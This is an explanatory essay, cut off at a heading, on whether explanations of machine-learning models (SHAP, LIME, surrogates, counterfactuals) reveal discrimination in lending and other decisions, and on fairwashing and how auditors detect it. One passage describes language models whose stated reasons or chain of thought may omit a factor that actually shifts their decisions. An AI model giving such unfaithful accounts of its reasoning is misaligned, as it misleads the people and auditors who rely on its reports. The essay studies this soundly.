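# Can explanations of AI models reveal discrimination, and can they win trust without being accurate?

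## What counts as discrimination, an explanation and a faithful explanation

Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use machine-learning models when deciding who gets a loan, an interview, bail or extra treatment. These models are programs that learn from past records how to sort new cases. Many are too complex for anyone, including the people who built them, to follow from input to output. Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretability, develop methods that produce explanations of why a model gave a particular output. They often propose using these explanations to check whether a model discriminates. A long-standing worry is that an explanation can convince its readers and still misdescribe the model.

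Suppose a lender in the United States refuses an applicant a car loan because its model gives her too low a score. American credit law requires the lender to tell her its principal reasons. Saying only that she fell short of the passing score is not enough, according to the regulation quoted in *Circular 2022-03* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules on consumer credit. So the lender sends her a letter that gives "length of residence" as the reason. *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, uses that phrase as an example. Under the commentary, the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against her, or even say that her time at the address was too short.

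Does "length of residence" show her, or a regulator, whether the model treats people worse because of their race, sex or age? Did her length of residence actually lower the score? Answering one question does not answer the other. The reason may be true of a model that puts recent immigrants at a disadvantage, since they have had less time to live at one address. It may also be false, because the separate software that produced it misdescribed the model, even though the model treats everyone evenly.

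The same refusal can have more than one accurate explanation. Under the commentary, reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but lenders may choose among several methods of selecting them. One method compares the applicant with people who only just passed, another with all applicants. Suppose an applicant scored 5 points for residence and 20 for existing debts. If those who only just passed averaged 15 and 25, her largest shortfall is in residence (10 points, against 5 for debts). If all applicants averaged 12 and 35, her largest shortfall is in debts (15 points, against 7 for residence). Either letter would name a factor the model really scored, but she would draw a different conclusion from each.

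### Direct use and unequal effect

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or religion, that certain decisions may not legally or ethically depend on. For American lenders, protected attributes also include national origin, marital status and income from public assistance, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. Postcode is the usual example, because people of different races often live in different places. The number of years someone has lived at one address may also be a proxy.

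Researchers look for discrimination in at least two ways, which can give opposite results. The group gap is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions, P(approval | group A) − P(approval | group B). When it is zero, the model satisfies demographic parity, the term used in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) and most of the technical literature. The swap test works on one application at a time. The tester changes only the signs of a protected attribute, such as a ticked box or a first name that suggests a particular ethnicity, and runs the model again to see whether the decision changes.

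Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 80 live in the north of the city, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 do. A model that approves northern postcodes and refuses southern ones doesn't use the group label, so the swap test changes no decisions. It still approves 80% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 50 percentage points. Now suppose the lender changes the model to also approve southern applicants who belong to group B and earn more than $30,000, and that 50 of the 70 southern Bs earn that much. Both groups then have an approval rate of 80%, so the gap is zero. But the model fails the swap test, because each of those 50 people would be refused if their form listed them in group A.

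Counterfactual fairness is more demanding than the swap, because it requires the prediction to stay the same when the attribute changes together with everything the attribute causes. If belonging to group B makes a person more likely to live in the south, then a B applicant from the south might have lived in the north as an A, and the postcode model would have approved them. Testing for this requires a causal account of who lives where and why, which the loan records alone do not supply. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the whole exercise, arguing that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex means socially, so nobody can change one and keep the other fixed. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) discusses their argument.

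A group gap does not prove wrongdoing either. Suppose the 80 northern As and the 30 northern Bs are exactly the people who would repay. The postcode model then approves everyone in both groups who would repay and no one else, yet the gap is still 50 points. To close it, the lender would have to change at least 50 decisions, each time refusing someone who would repay or approving someone who would not. Whether the lender should do so depends on why repayment differs between the groups, which cannot be determined from statistics about decisions.

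American lawyers speak of disparate treatment when a decision depends on the attribute itself, and of disparate impact when a neutral-looking rule has an unequal effect. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize liability for disparate impact, according to the agency's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Under the rule's wording, as reproduced by National Law Review, a neutral criterion falls under the Act's ban only if it serves as a proxy that the lender designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a group. Under that wording, the postcode model would be unlawful for a car loan only if the lender had chosen postcodes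 for that purpose. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* points out that claims about unequal effect survive for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws are unchanged. The rule may not last, since two organizations sued to overturn parts of it on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

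Using group membership directly is sometimes fairer than leaving it out. Deck and colleagues give the example of admission tests, where applicants with money can pay for coaching and retake the test, so the same score may predict different things about students from different groups. A model that takes group membership as an input can allow for this, while one that doesn't will apply whatever pattern fits the majority.

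### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations in this field are post hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input feature or word a score for its contribution. LIME, a widely used attribution method, makes many altered copies of a single application, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The weights in that sum are the scores. SHAP, the main alternative, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. It compares the model's expected output with and without knowledge of a given feature, repeats the comparison for every combination of the other features and takes a weighted average. The scores add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output. For the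 refused applicant, the scores might be −12 for length of residence, −5 for debts and +3 for income.

LIME's weighted sum is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one and is used to explain it, though it covers only the neighbourhood of one case. Other surrogates, such as a short decision tree or a list of if-then rules, cover every case. The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model. A tree that matches the lender's model on 950 of 1,000 applications has a fidelity of 95%, but the other 50 applicants could all belong to one group. A surrogate with high fidelity may also rely on different inputs from the model. If every northerner among the 200 applicants happened to earn more than $40,000 and every southerner less, a tree that split on income alone would have perfect fidelity to the postcode model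 on those people without using postcode.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, typically the smallest one, that would have reversed the decision. For example, the applicant would have got the loan if she had been at her address for 24 months instead of 14. The method resembles the swap test, but it can change any feature, and it is usually meant to show the applicant what she could do differently. It can also expose a disparity that approval rates miss. Two groups may be refused at the same rate, while the refused members of one would need much larger changes to be approved. Deck and colleagues discuss this difference under the fairness of recourse. They add that a counterfactual, like an attribution from LIME or SHAP, carries little information about the decision process. Several changes could have reversed the same refusal, and the method reports whichever one it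 finds.

Researchers with access to a model's inner workings can inspect those instead. A neural network computes its output through layers of numerical units, so inspecting it means finding out what different patterns of activity represent and which of them the output depends on. The most ambitious version, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the computation. This work takes expert knowledge, and applicants and outside auditors seldom have the necessary access. Some researchers, most prominently Cynthia Rudin, would avoid the problem by building models that people can read directly, such as short rule lists. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) advises caution here too. Many people had treated attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weigh the words of its input against each other, as a built-in explanation until several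 studies cast doubt on them.

Language models added another kind of explanation, because users can ask them for one. Stated reasons are what a language model writes about why it decided as it did, before or after its answer. The reasoning text before the answer is called the chain of thought. Stated reasons need no extra software, and anyone can read them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) judge them highly plausible but questionably faithful in the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*. They argue that a model writes its reasons by the same process that produces its answers, with no separate record of that process to draw on, and that asking for reasons can itself change the answer. They give grounds for doubt but do not measure faithfulness. If they are right, a language model that screens loan applications could have an unverbalized bias, a factor that systematically shifts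 its decisions but rarely appears in its stated reasons.

### Faithful, plausible and persuasive

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports the factors and steps that produced the output. Plausibility is the degree to which it seems reasonable to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for separating the two after finding that many papers conflated them or did not specify which they were measuring. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and note that other writers call this persuasiveness. Here, persuasiveness means the degree to which an explanation makes people accept the output or trust the model, because a reader can find an explanation reasonable and still not act on it. The refused applicant may think "length of residence" a sensible thing for a lender to ask about and still dispute the refusal. Another applicant may give up because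 the letter looks official, without having thought about the reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg invent a case in which an explanation's plausibility has nothing to do with its faithfulness. A program highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. In fact, it highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to follow the model when the highlighting looks sensible, and they do better at their task as a result, even though the highlighting doesn't reflect how the model reached its answers. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence of faithfulness, though they may be a good reason to use the program. In other settings, the same mismatch would be disastrous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful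 explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

If people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, they need another test. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests then in use, without endorsing any of them. The first is that two models give the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a good method should explain both alike. This can easily fail on a limited set of cases, as it does for the income tree and the postcode model, which agree on all 200 applicants. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, so explanations should not change much between near-identical cases. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. This assumption is the basis for the erasure test, which deletes the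 words that an attribution ranks highest and checks whether the output changes.

Herrewijnen and colleagues find fault with all three when they are applied to language models. The same model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and a missing comma can change an answer. A model may also still classify a review as positive after the tester has removed every word that expresses a feeling. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this could show the explanation was unfaithful, since the words it pointed to made no difference. But they also warn that removing words may make the model behave in ways it never does on ordinary text, in which case the test has measured something other than faithfulness.

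Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it is wrong, and we learn very little from calling it "unfaithful" for that reason. They would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input. This seems the right standard for the loan letter. The applicant does not need the whole computation, but she does need the letter to name a factor that counted heavily in her own case.

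### Warranted trust and the hope for fairness

Persuading people to trust a model helps them only if the model deserves their trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that people trust a model to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract, and that trust exists only where they stand to lose if the model fails. A loan officer might trust a model to predict repayment but not to ignore race. Her trust is warranted if it is caused by the model's actual capacity to keep the contract. This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, make the model worse or better, and measure again. Warranted trust should fall or rise with the change. Suppose the lender replaced its model with one that penalized group B, and applicants who read the new letters trusted it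 just as much as before. Their trust would be unwarranted, and it would have been unwarranted even when the model was fair, because the model's fairness didn't cause it. An explanation therefore also succeeds when it leads people to distrust a bad model.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues describe two ways to arrive at warranted trust, only one of which depends on explanations. In the first, a person understands how the model reasons and finds that it reasons as she thinks it should, which requires a faithful explanation. In the second, she relies on the model's record in tests that resemble the cases she cares about. For discrimination, such a test could be an outcome audit, which compares a system's decisions across groups without examining how it reaches them.

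Many researchers have hoped that explanations could do more than this. Deck and colleagues collected 175 scientific articles on explanation and fairness and sorted their claims into seven types. The claims are that explanations help to achieve fairness in general; let people report unfairness, trace its sources and reduce it; help people judge whether a system is fair; make people see it as fairer; and help people put their own idea of fairness into practice. Deck and colleagues searched for the articles in September 2022, so their catalogue mostly covers the era of LIME and SHAP, before chatbots came into general use. They concluded that many of the claims were vague, gave no moral argument for the kind of fairness they assumed, or relied on abilities the methods did not have.

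The claim that explanations make people see a system as fairer is the oddest of the seven, because this effect is not obviously a benefit, and even an unfair lender would welcome it. Deck and colleagues suggest a better aim, that people should see a system as fair if and only if it is fair. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues set a similar standard for trust.

The claim that explanations let people report unfairness is more substantial, and much practice relies on it. A low attribution score for race or sex does not guarantee a small gap between groups, though some of the articles assume it does. The postcode model does not use the group label, so the label should score zero, yet the gap is 50 points. Deck and colleagues argue that a low score is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal rates, because proxies can carry the same information and because the groups may differ in the outcome that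 the model predicts. They doubt that an auditor concerned with equal rates needs an explanation at all.

Approval rates can still miss differences in how a model weighs income and debt for each group. Popoola and Sheppard picture two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it subtracts more for one applicant's debt and adds more for the other's income. Suppose the pass mark is 15 points. The applicant from group A gets 40 points for income and loses 10 for debt, totalling 30, while the applicant from group B gets 35 and loses 15, totalling 20. Both pass, and a swap test on either would not change the decision. But if their debts doubled, the totals would fall to 20 and 5, and only the applicant from group A would get the loan. A faithful account of the weights would reveal the difference immediately, whereas an auditor who had only the decisions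 would have to wait for, or invent, an applicant with heavier debts.

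## What the mathematics of explanations allows

Suppose the lender replaces its yes-or-no postcode rule with a score:

score = 0.6 × income + 0.4 × favoured postcode

Income ranges from 0 to 1, and favoured postcode is 1 for applicants in the north of the city and 0 for those in the south. Both groups average 0.5 on income and, as before, 80% of group A and 30% of group B live in the north. The mean score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62 in group A and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 in group B. Because group membership does not appear in the formula, SHAP in its usual form gives it a score of zero and attributes the whole 0.20 difference between the groups to postcode.

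### How a Shapley score is calculated

SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, the game-theory rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. For input i of a model with n inputs, the score is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The factorials count the orders in which an applicant's details could be revealed one at a time. The score φ(i) is the average change in the expected output when detail i is revealed, taken over all those orders.

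A northern applicant with an income of 0.7 has a score of 0.82. If the two groups are the same size, 55% of all applicants live in the north and the average score is 0.52. The two inputs can be revealed in only two orders. Revealing her postcode first raises the expected score from 0.52 to 0.70, and revealing it after her income raises it from 0.64 to 0.82. The increase is 0.18 both times, so postcode's contribution is 0.18. The same calculation gives 0.12 for income.

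The two scores add up to 0.30, her score minus the average, as SHAP scores always do. In symbols, this additivity is

φ(1) + … + φ(n) = f(x) − E f(X)

Here f(x) is the applicant's output and E f(X) is the average output. Other writers call the property efficiency or completeness. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that, for a weighted sum like the lender's, the calculation reduces to φ(i) = β(i) × (x(i) − μ(i)), the weight times the applicant's distance from the average. Anyone who knows the averages can therefore calculate the lender's weights from the scores. This no longer works when inputs interact, for example when the model gives income more weight in the north than in the south.

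### Splitting a gap between groups

Since additivity holds for each applicant, it also holds for averages. Take the mean of both sides over group A, do the same for group B, and subtract. E f(X) appears in both and drops out, which leaves

mean score in A − mean score in B = Σ [ mean φ(i) in A − mean φ(i) in B ]

In the example, postcode's contribution averages +0.10 in group A and −0.10 in group B. Income's contribution averages zero in both, so postcode accounts for the entire 0.20 difference between the groups.

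The group gap is a difference in approval rates, so it depends on the pass mark as well as the scores. If everyone had an income of 0.5, northerners would score 0.70 and southerners 0.30. A pass mark of 0.60 would approve only the northerners, who make up 80% of group A and 30% of group B, so the gap would be 50 points. A pass mark of 0.25 would approve everyone and leave no gap. The groups' mean scores would differ by 0.20 in both cases. To split the group gap, an analyst has to apply the Shapley formula to the decision, counted as 1 or 0, instead of the score.

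*Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) builds the comparison between groups into the formula. It divides the model's output for each person by their group's share of the population, then gives the result a plus sign for one group and a minus sign for the other. The sign follows the person's real group, even when the calculation replaces their other details with somebody else's. Averaged over everyone, the contributions then sum exactly to the difference between the groups. Because the model outputs probabilities, this total equals the gap in approval rates between the groups for a lender that approves each applicant at random with that probability.

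They tried this on census records, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The gap between the sexes was 0.193. They then retrained the model until its output no longer depended on sex. The contribution of sex fell to zero, but the gap fell only to 0.184, and the two models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases. The contributions of marital status and relationship had risen to replace that of sex. These inputs acted as proxies, as in the postcode example, but here the model learned them from data. Shifting contributions from one input to another cannot reduce the total, which is the method's main advantage over looking only at the contribution of sex.

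An outcome audit would have found the 0.184 gap with one subtraction. Splitting the gap among the inputs also shows which ones it comes from, but the result depends on the model and the choice of method. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) adds statistical tests for each input's contribution and traces the gap between the sexes in census income data to age, hours worked and marital status. Knowing that an input contributes to the gap does not settle whether the lender may use it. In Begley and colleagues' original model, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other single input but also contributed heavily to the gap, and they suggest weighing the two contributions against each other. An American lender would not have that option, because marital status is a protected attribute in credit.

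### Contributions that cancel

Begley and colleagues also corrected the original model so that men and women had almost equal outcomes. They then split the small remaining gap among the model's inputs. Marital status and other inputs made large contributions in one direction, but opposite contributions from sex and relationship nearly cancelled them, so the corrected model had reached near-equality partly by using sex.

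The lender could end up in a similar position without using group membership at all. Suppose it adds 0.4 for belonging to a credit union, and 30% of group A and 80% of group B belong to one. Both groups now average 0.74. Postcode still contributes +0.20 to the difference, and credit-union membership contributes −0.20. An outcome audit of the scores would find only equal means. But a southerner from group B who belongs to no credit union is still as badly off relative to a northerner as before, and the difference of 0.20 would return if the credit union closed.

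Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, measure how much of this goes on with a cancellation ratio:

C = 1 − |difference in output| / Σ |difference in contribution|

For the lender's original score the ratio is 0, since nothing cancels. With the credit union it is 1 − 0/0.40 = 1. Researchers trained image models to detect skin cancer and glaucoma, and compared each sex or race with the average for patients who had the same true diagnosis. In models trained only to even out the outputs, the ratio at the selected settings was between 0.63 and 0.83. Penalizing differences in contributions as well lowered it to between 0.29 and 0.46. The same models also had smaller differences in error rates between groups, with almost no loss of accuracy.

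These results suggest that cancellation is common when engineers train only for equal outputs, though the exact ratios should be treated with some caution. The contributions Özbulak and colleagues calculate come from units in the network's last layer, which, unlike "postcode", have no everyday meaning, and their equation is exact only because the model ends in a weighted sum. The same sum can be written in other coordinates, and rotating them until a single unit carries the whole sum would bring the ratio to zero without changing any diagnosis. So a high ratio partly reflects how a network happens to spread information over its units. The problem is milder with named inputs, because the application form fixes what they are.

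### Whether an unused attribute gets a score

The zero for group membership depends on the assumption used to calculate v(S), the expected output, about the details not yet revealed. The interventional version fills them in from the whole population, ignoring any link with the details already revealed. The conditional version, also called observational, fills them in from people who share the revealed details. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes the choice of v(S) as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

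Suppose an analyst lists group membership as a third detail, alongside income and postcode, and that income is unrelated to the other two. Under the interventional version, revealing that an applicant belongs to group A moves nothing, because the postcode still comes from the whole population. Under the conditional version, it raises the expected score from 0.52 to 0.62, because most As live in the north. If her postcode is already known, it adds nothing. Averaging the two cases gives group membership 0.05 for every A and, by the same reasoning, −0.05 for every B. The formula and the applicants are the same, but the split of the gap changes:

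| Input | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Group membership | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in American health survey data on 25,535 people. They fitted a weighted sum that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero conditional score, because it is correlated with inputs that the model did use. The researchers suggest that conditional scores could help detect bias by exposing a model's reliance on proxies for an attribute that its builders excluded, but add that a simple analysis of correlations could find the proxies too. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that scores that ignore correlations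 can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute.

Researchers disagree about which version to use. The interventional version feeds the model combinations that no real person has, such as an applicant aged 20 with 25 years of employment, and the model's behaviour on them can be arbitrary. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland rejected it for risk management for this reason, while Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended it for nearly everything because the conditional version confuses association with cause. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats the disagreement as being about "indirect influence", or whether an input that the model never responds to should count as an input at all.

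Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, and for a refused loan they favour the interventional version. They trained a model on records from LendingClub, an online lending site, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and set the top-ranked ones to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking, as one would expect, since changing a feature the model ignores cannot help an applicant. For discrimination, the two versions correspond roughly to the legal distinction between using an attribute and having an unequal effect. A proxy alone can give race a non-zero conditional score, so that score does not prove the model uses race, and a model with a zero interventional score for race may still use proxies. Readers of a Shapley score for a protected attribute therefore most need to know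 which version it is. Most reports will mean the interventional one, which is easier to estimate and which the most widely used software relies on.

Non-zero scores can also mislead. Suppose a test mark is ability plus the effect of coaching, and coaching is unrelated to ability. The best estimate of ability is the mark minus the effect of coaching, so almost any method gives coaching a non-zero score, although coaching on its own gives no information about ability. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME, gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that give suppressors weight. A protected attribute may therefore get a score because the model uses it to correct another input, as in the admission tests that Deck and colleagues describe.

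### What attribution scores cannot establish

The lender's formula is a plain weighted sum, but lenders that use machine learning seldom have one. For more flexible models, *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that someone who uses certain attributions to infer how the model behaves may do no better than random guessing. The theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete, which is the additivity described above, and linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate pieces, its attributions are built up from those of the pieces. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline case to the case in question. The theorems also require a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that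 neural networks easily meet.

A model with one input is enough to see why. Suppose the score depends only on months at the current address. Half of the comparison applicants have 6 months and score 0.30, and half have 36 months and score 0.74, so the average is 0.52. Our applicant has 14 months and scores 0.40, and additivity requires her attribution to be the difference between her score and the average, −0.12. Now suppose two models give these same scores at 6, 14 and 36 months, but the first rises steadily from 6 to 36 months while the second dips to 0.20 at 20 months. Both give her an attribution of −0.12, yet if she waits six months and reapplies, her score rises under the first model and falls under the second. The attribution depends only on her score and the average, and neither determines how the score changes near 14 months. Linearity extends the argument to one input among many.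 The argument requires a model flexible enough to bend between these points and comparison applicants whose values are not all close to hers.

Suppose an auditor must decide from the attribution whether more months would help or hurt. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test based on the attribution can be no better than tossing a coin. Whatever cut-off the auditor picks, the test can give the answer "help" equally often whether or not it is true. They apply the result to recourse (what an applicant should change) and to finding spurious features (inputs that the model relies on but should not). The second task is close to looking for discrimination.

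Protected attributes can escape notice in a similar way. Suppose the groups are the same size, half of each own their homes, and a model gives these scores:

| | Owns home | Rents |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Group B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The average score is 0.5. For a homeowner from group A, revealing the group first lowers the expected score from 0.5 to 0.4, and revealing it after home ownership raises it from 0.5 to 0.6. These changes cancel, so her group membership gets a Shapley score of exactly zero. But with a pass mark of 0.5, she would be refused if her form listed her in group B. Her Shapley score does not show this, but a swap test finds it with one extra run of the model.

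The theorems do not cover every case. In a weighted sum, attributions do recover the weights, because the model's response to each input is a straight line. A gradient, the model's rate of change at the applicant's exact values, correctly predicts the effect of a tiny change, but not of a change of six months. Most usefully, an auditor with a precise question can submit altered applications to the model and examine its outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated queries over more elaborate attribution methods. The theorems establish what can happen but not how often, so experiments are needed to find out how well attributions perform on real models.

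*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, which seems a little harsh given their advice about queries. Its own impossibility result is in one respect more worrying, because a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make ordinary attributions fail, even when the function is extremely simple. It proposes scoring groups of inputs together. For a lender, that might mean one score for everything connected with where an applicant lives.

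In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models the lender might be using, given what the reader already knows. The decision rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative only if the models that remain form a less complex class than those left by the decision alone, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. By this standard, an explanation that merely repeats the decision is uninformative, although it is perfectly faithful.

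Many familiar methods fail too. A SHAP explanation is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, and neither a gradient nor a counterfactual is informative if she knows only that the model is a smooth function. Each may exclude some models, but the remaining ones can still behave in almost any way on other inputs. With more knowledge of the model, some of these methods become informative: SHAP for shallow trees, and counterfactuals for models whose output cannot change faster than a known rate. The lender could also help by stating that an explanation holds for everyone within a certain distance of the applicant. The standard is demanding, because an uninformative explanation may still answer a narrow question. For example, an applicant can learn from a gradient exactly what a tiny change would do, even though she learns almost nothing about anyone else.

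Popoola and Sheppard say post hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a decision process is fair. The theorems support this claim for a reader who has only the scores and knows little about the model, but not for an auditor who can run the model on any application she likes, at least for questions as definite as the swap test.

### How far a surrogate can be wrong

A surrogate avoids some of these difficulties because people can read all of it, including its group gap. How close is that gap to the model's? Suppose the model approves a share p(A) of group A and the surrogate a share q(A). The two shares can differ only through applicants on whom model and surrogate disagree, so |q(A) − p(A)| is at most 1 − fidelity in A. The same goes for group B. At worst, the errors push the groups in opposite directions and add up:

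|surrogate's gap − model's gap| ≤ (1 − fidelity in A) + (1 − fidelity in B)

With 95% fidelity in each group, the surrogate's gap in approval rates can differ from the model's by 10 percentage points. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and the model approves 60 from group A and 50 from group B, a gap of 10 points. A surrogate that refuses five of those 60 and approves five more from group B would approve 55 from each group. It would show no gap, yet still match 95% of the model's decisions in both groups.

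If fidelity is only reported overall, the error in the gap between groups can be even larger, because all the errors may fall on one group. If that group makes up 100 of 1,000 applicants, 95% fidelity overall could mean 50% fidelity for that group, and the gap could be off by 50 percentage points.

Errors that fall evenly on both groups distort the gap as well. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, work with two rates in each group: T, the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and F, the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate approves. The surrogate's approval rate is then q = T × p + F × (1 − p). If T and F are the same in both groups, subtracting one group from the other gives

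surrogate's gap = (T − F) × model's gap

With T at 95% and F at 5%, the original postcode rule's 50-point gap shrinks to 45 points. An honest but imperfect surrogate of this kind always makes an unfair model look somewhat fairer than it is. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully eliminate this understatement while the model has a gap. That holds for imperfect surrogates with equal error rates, but one with unequal rates may also exaggerate the gap.

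Some explanations are designed to misrepresent a model so that it looks fair, a practice called fairwashing (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019, *Fairwashing*). Under Shamsabadi and colleagues' formula, any distortion beyond the even shrinkage must come from differences in T or F between the groups, so an auditor checking for fairwashing should compare those rates. Comparing fidelity alone is not enough, because it can be equal when T and F differ. In the example with 55 approvals from each group, fidelity is 95% in both, but T is 92% in group A and 100% in group B, while F is 0% in group A and 10% in group B. The auditor needs only the decisions that people received and the surrogate's answers for the same people, so the company can keep its model secret.

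The check combines the differences into one number and raises an alarm above a threshold. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested it on three datasets, including COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending. When they halved the gap shown by decision trees imitating one of the COMPAS models, the number rose fourfold. How far a surrogate can understate the gap depends on the threshold. For another COMPAS model, with a gap of 21.4 points, a surrogate showing no gap could pass at a threshold of 0.2. At 0.1, the smallest gap that could pass was 10.7 points. With a very strict threshold, the check would also raise alarms about honest surrogates, particularly when few people have complained and the rates are based on small numbers.

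An auditor who can run this check already has the model's decisions for people in both groups, so she could calculate the group gap for those people without a surrogate. The check shows whether the surrogate imitates the decisions equally well for both groups, but not whether it relies on the same inputs as the model. The income tree from the earlier example would pass with no errors in either group.

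## Tests on models whose bias is already known

To measure how often explanations miss discrimination, researchers need models whose bias they already know. They can plant a bias by altering the training data until the model relies on a chosen signal, or they can measure an ordinary model's bias with swap tests. They then generate explanations of the model's decisions and check whether each one reveals the bias.

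### Scores for words that name a group

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment on hate-speech detectors, models that decide whether an online comment is toxic. A biased detector might remove harmless comments because they mention Muslims. The researchers used comments from two public collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, that each referred to a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is a good reason to call a comment toxic. They tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they mostly trained for the task, and three small chat models, which they simply asked for a yes or no.

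They measured bias with a swap test that records the size of the change:

unfairness(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x′) |

Here f(x) is the probability the model gives to its own verdict on comment x, and the average is over versions x′ that name the other groups instead. Suppose a model gives "My Muslim neighbours are always arguing" a 70% probability of being toxic. The probability is 58% with "Christian" and 62% with "Jewish", so the average is 60% and the unfairness is 10 percentage points.

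Next they produced feature attributions, using 16 variants of the common methods. Among the scores for words that name a group, the researchers took the one furthest from zero and called it the model's reliance on sensitive words. If reliance is a good sign of bias, it should be large for the comments where unfairness is large. They checked this with a correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. These are some of the results for race on Civil Comments, for BERT and for Qwen3-4B, one of the chat models:

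| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SHAP (sampled version) | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion removes a word and records how much the probability changes. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. The two gradient rows differ only in how they reduce this list to a single score. One uses the mean, which lets positive and negative entries cancel, and the other uses the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which prevents this.

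Wang and colleagues conclude that the best methods detect biased predictions effectively. They found similar patterns on the other models, on Jigsaw and on 1,000 tweets that chat models sorted by sentiment. Their conclusion seems fair for BERT but less so for Qwen3-4B, where a correlation of 0.32 means that reliance accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness. The choice of method also matters greatly, since SHAP, which many auditors would try first, was nearly useless on the chat model.

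The researchers calculated the correlations separately for each group and each verdict, then averaged their absolute values, so a method also got credit where its scores fell as unfairness rose. An auditor could use such a score only if she already knew whether it rose or fell with unfairness.

### Asking a language model instead

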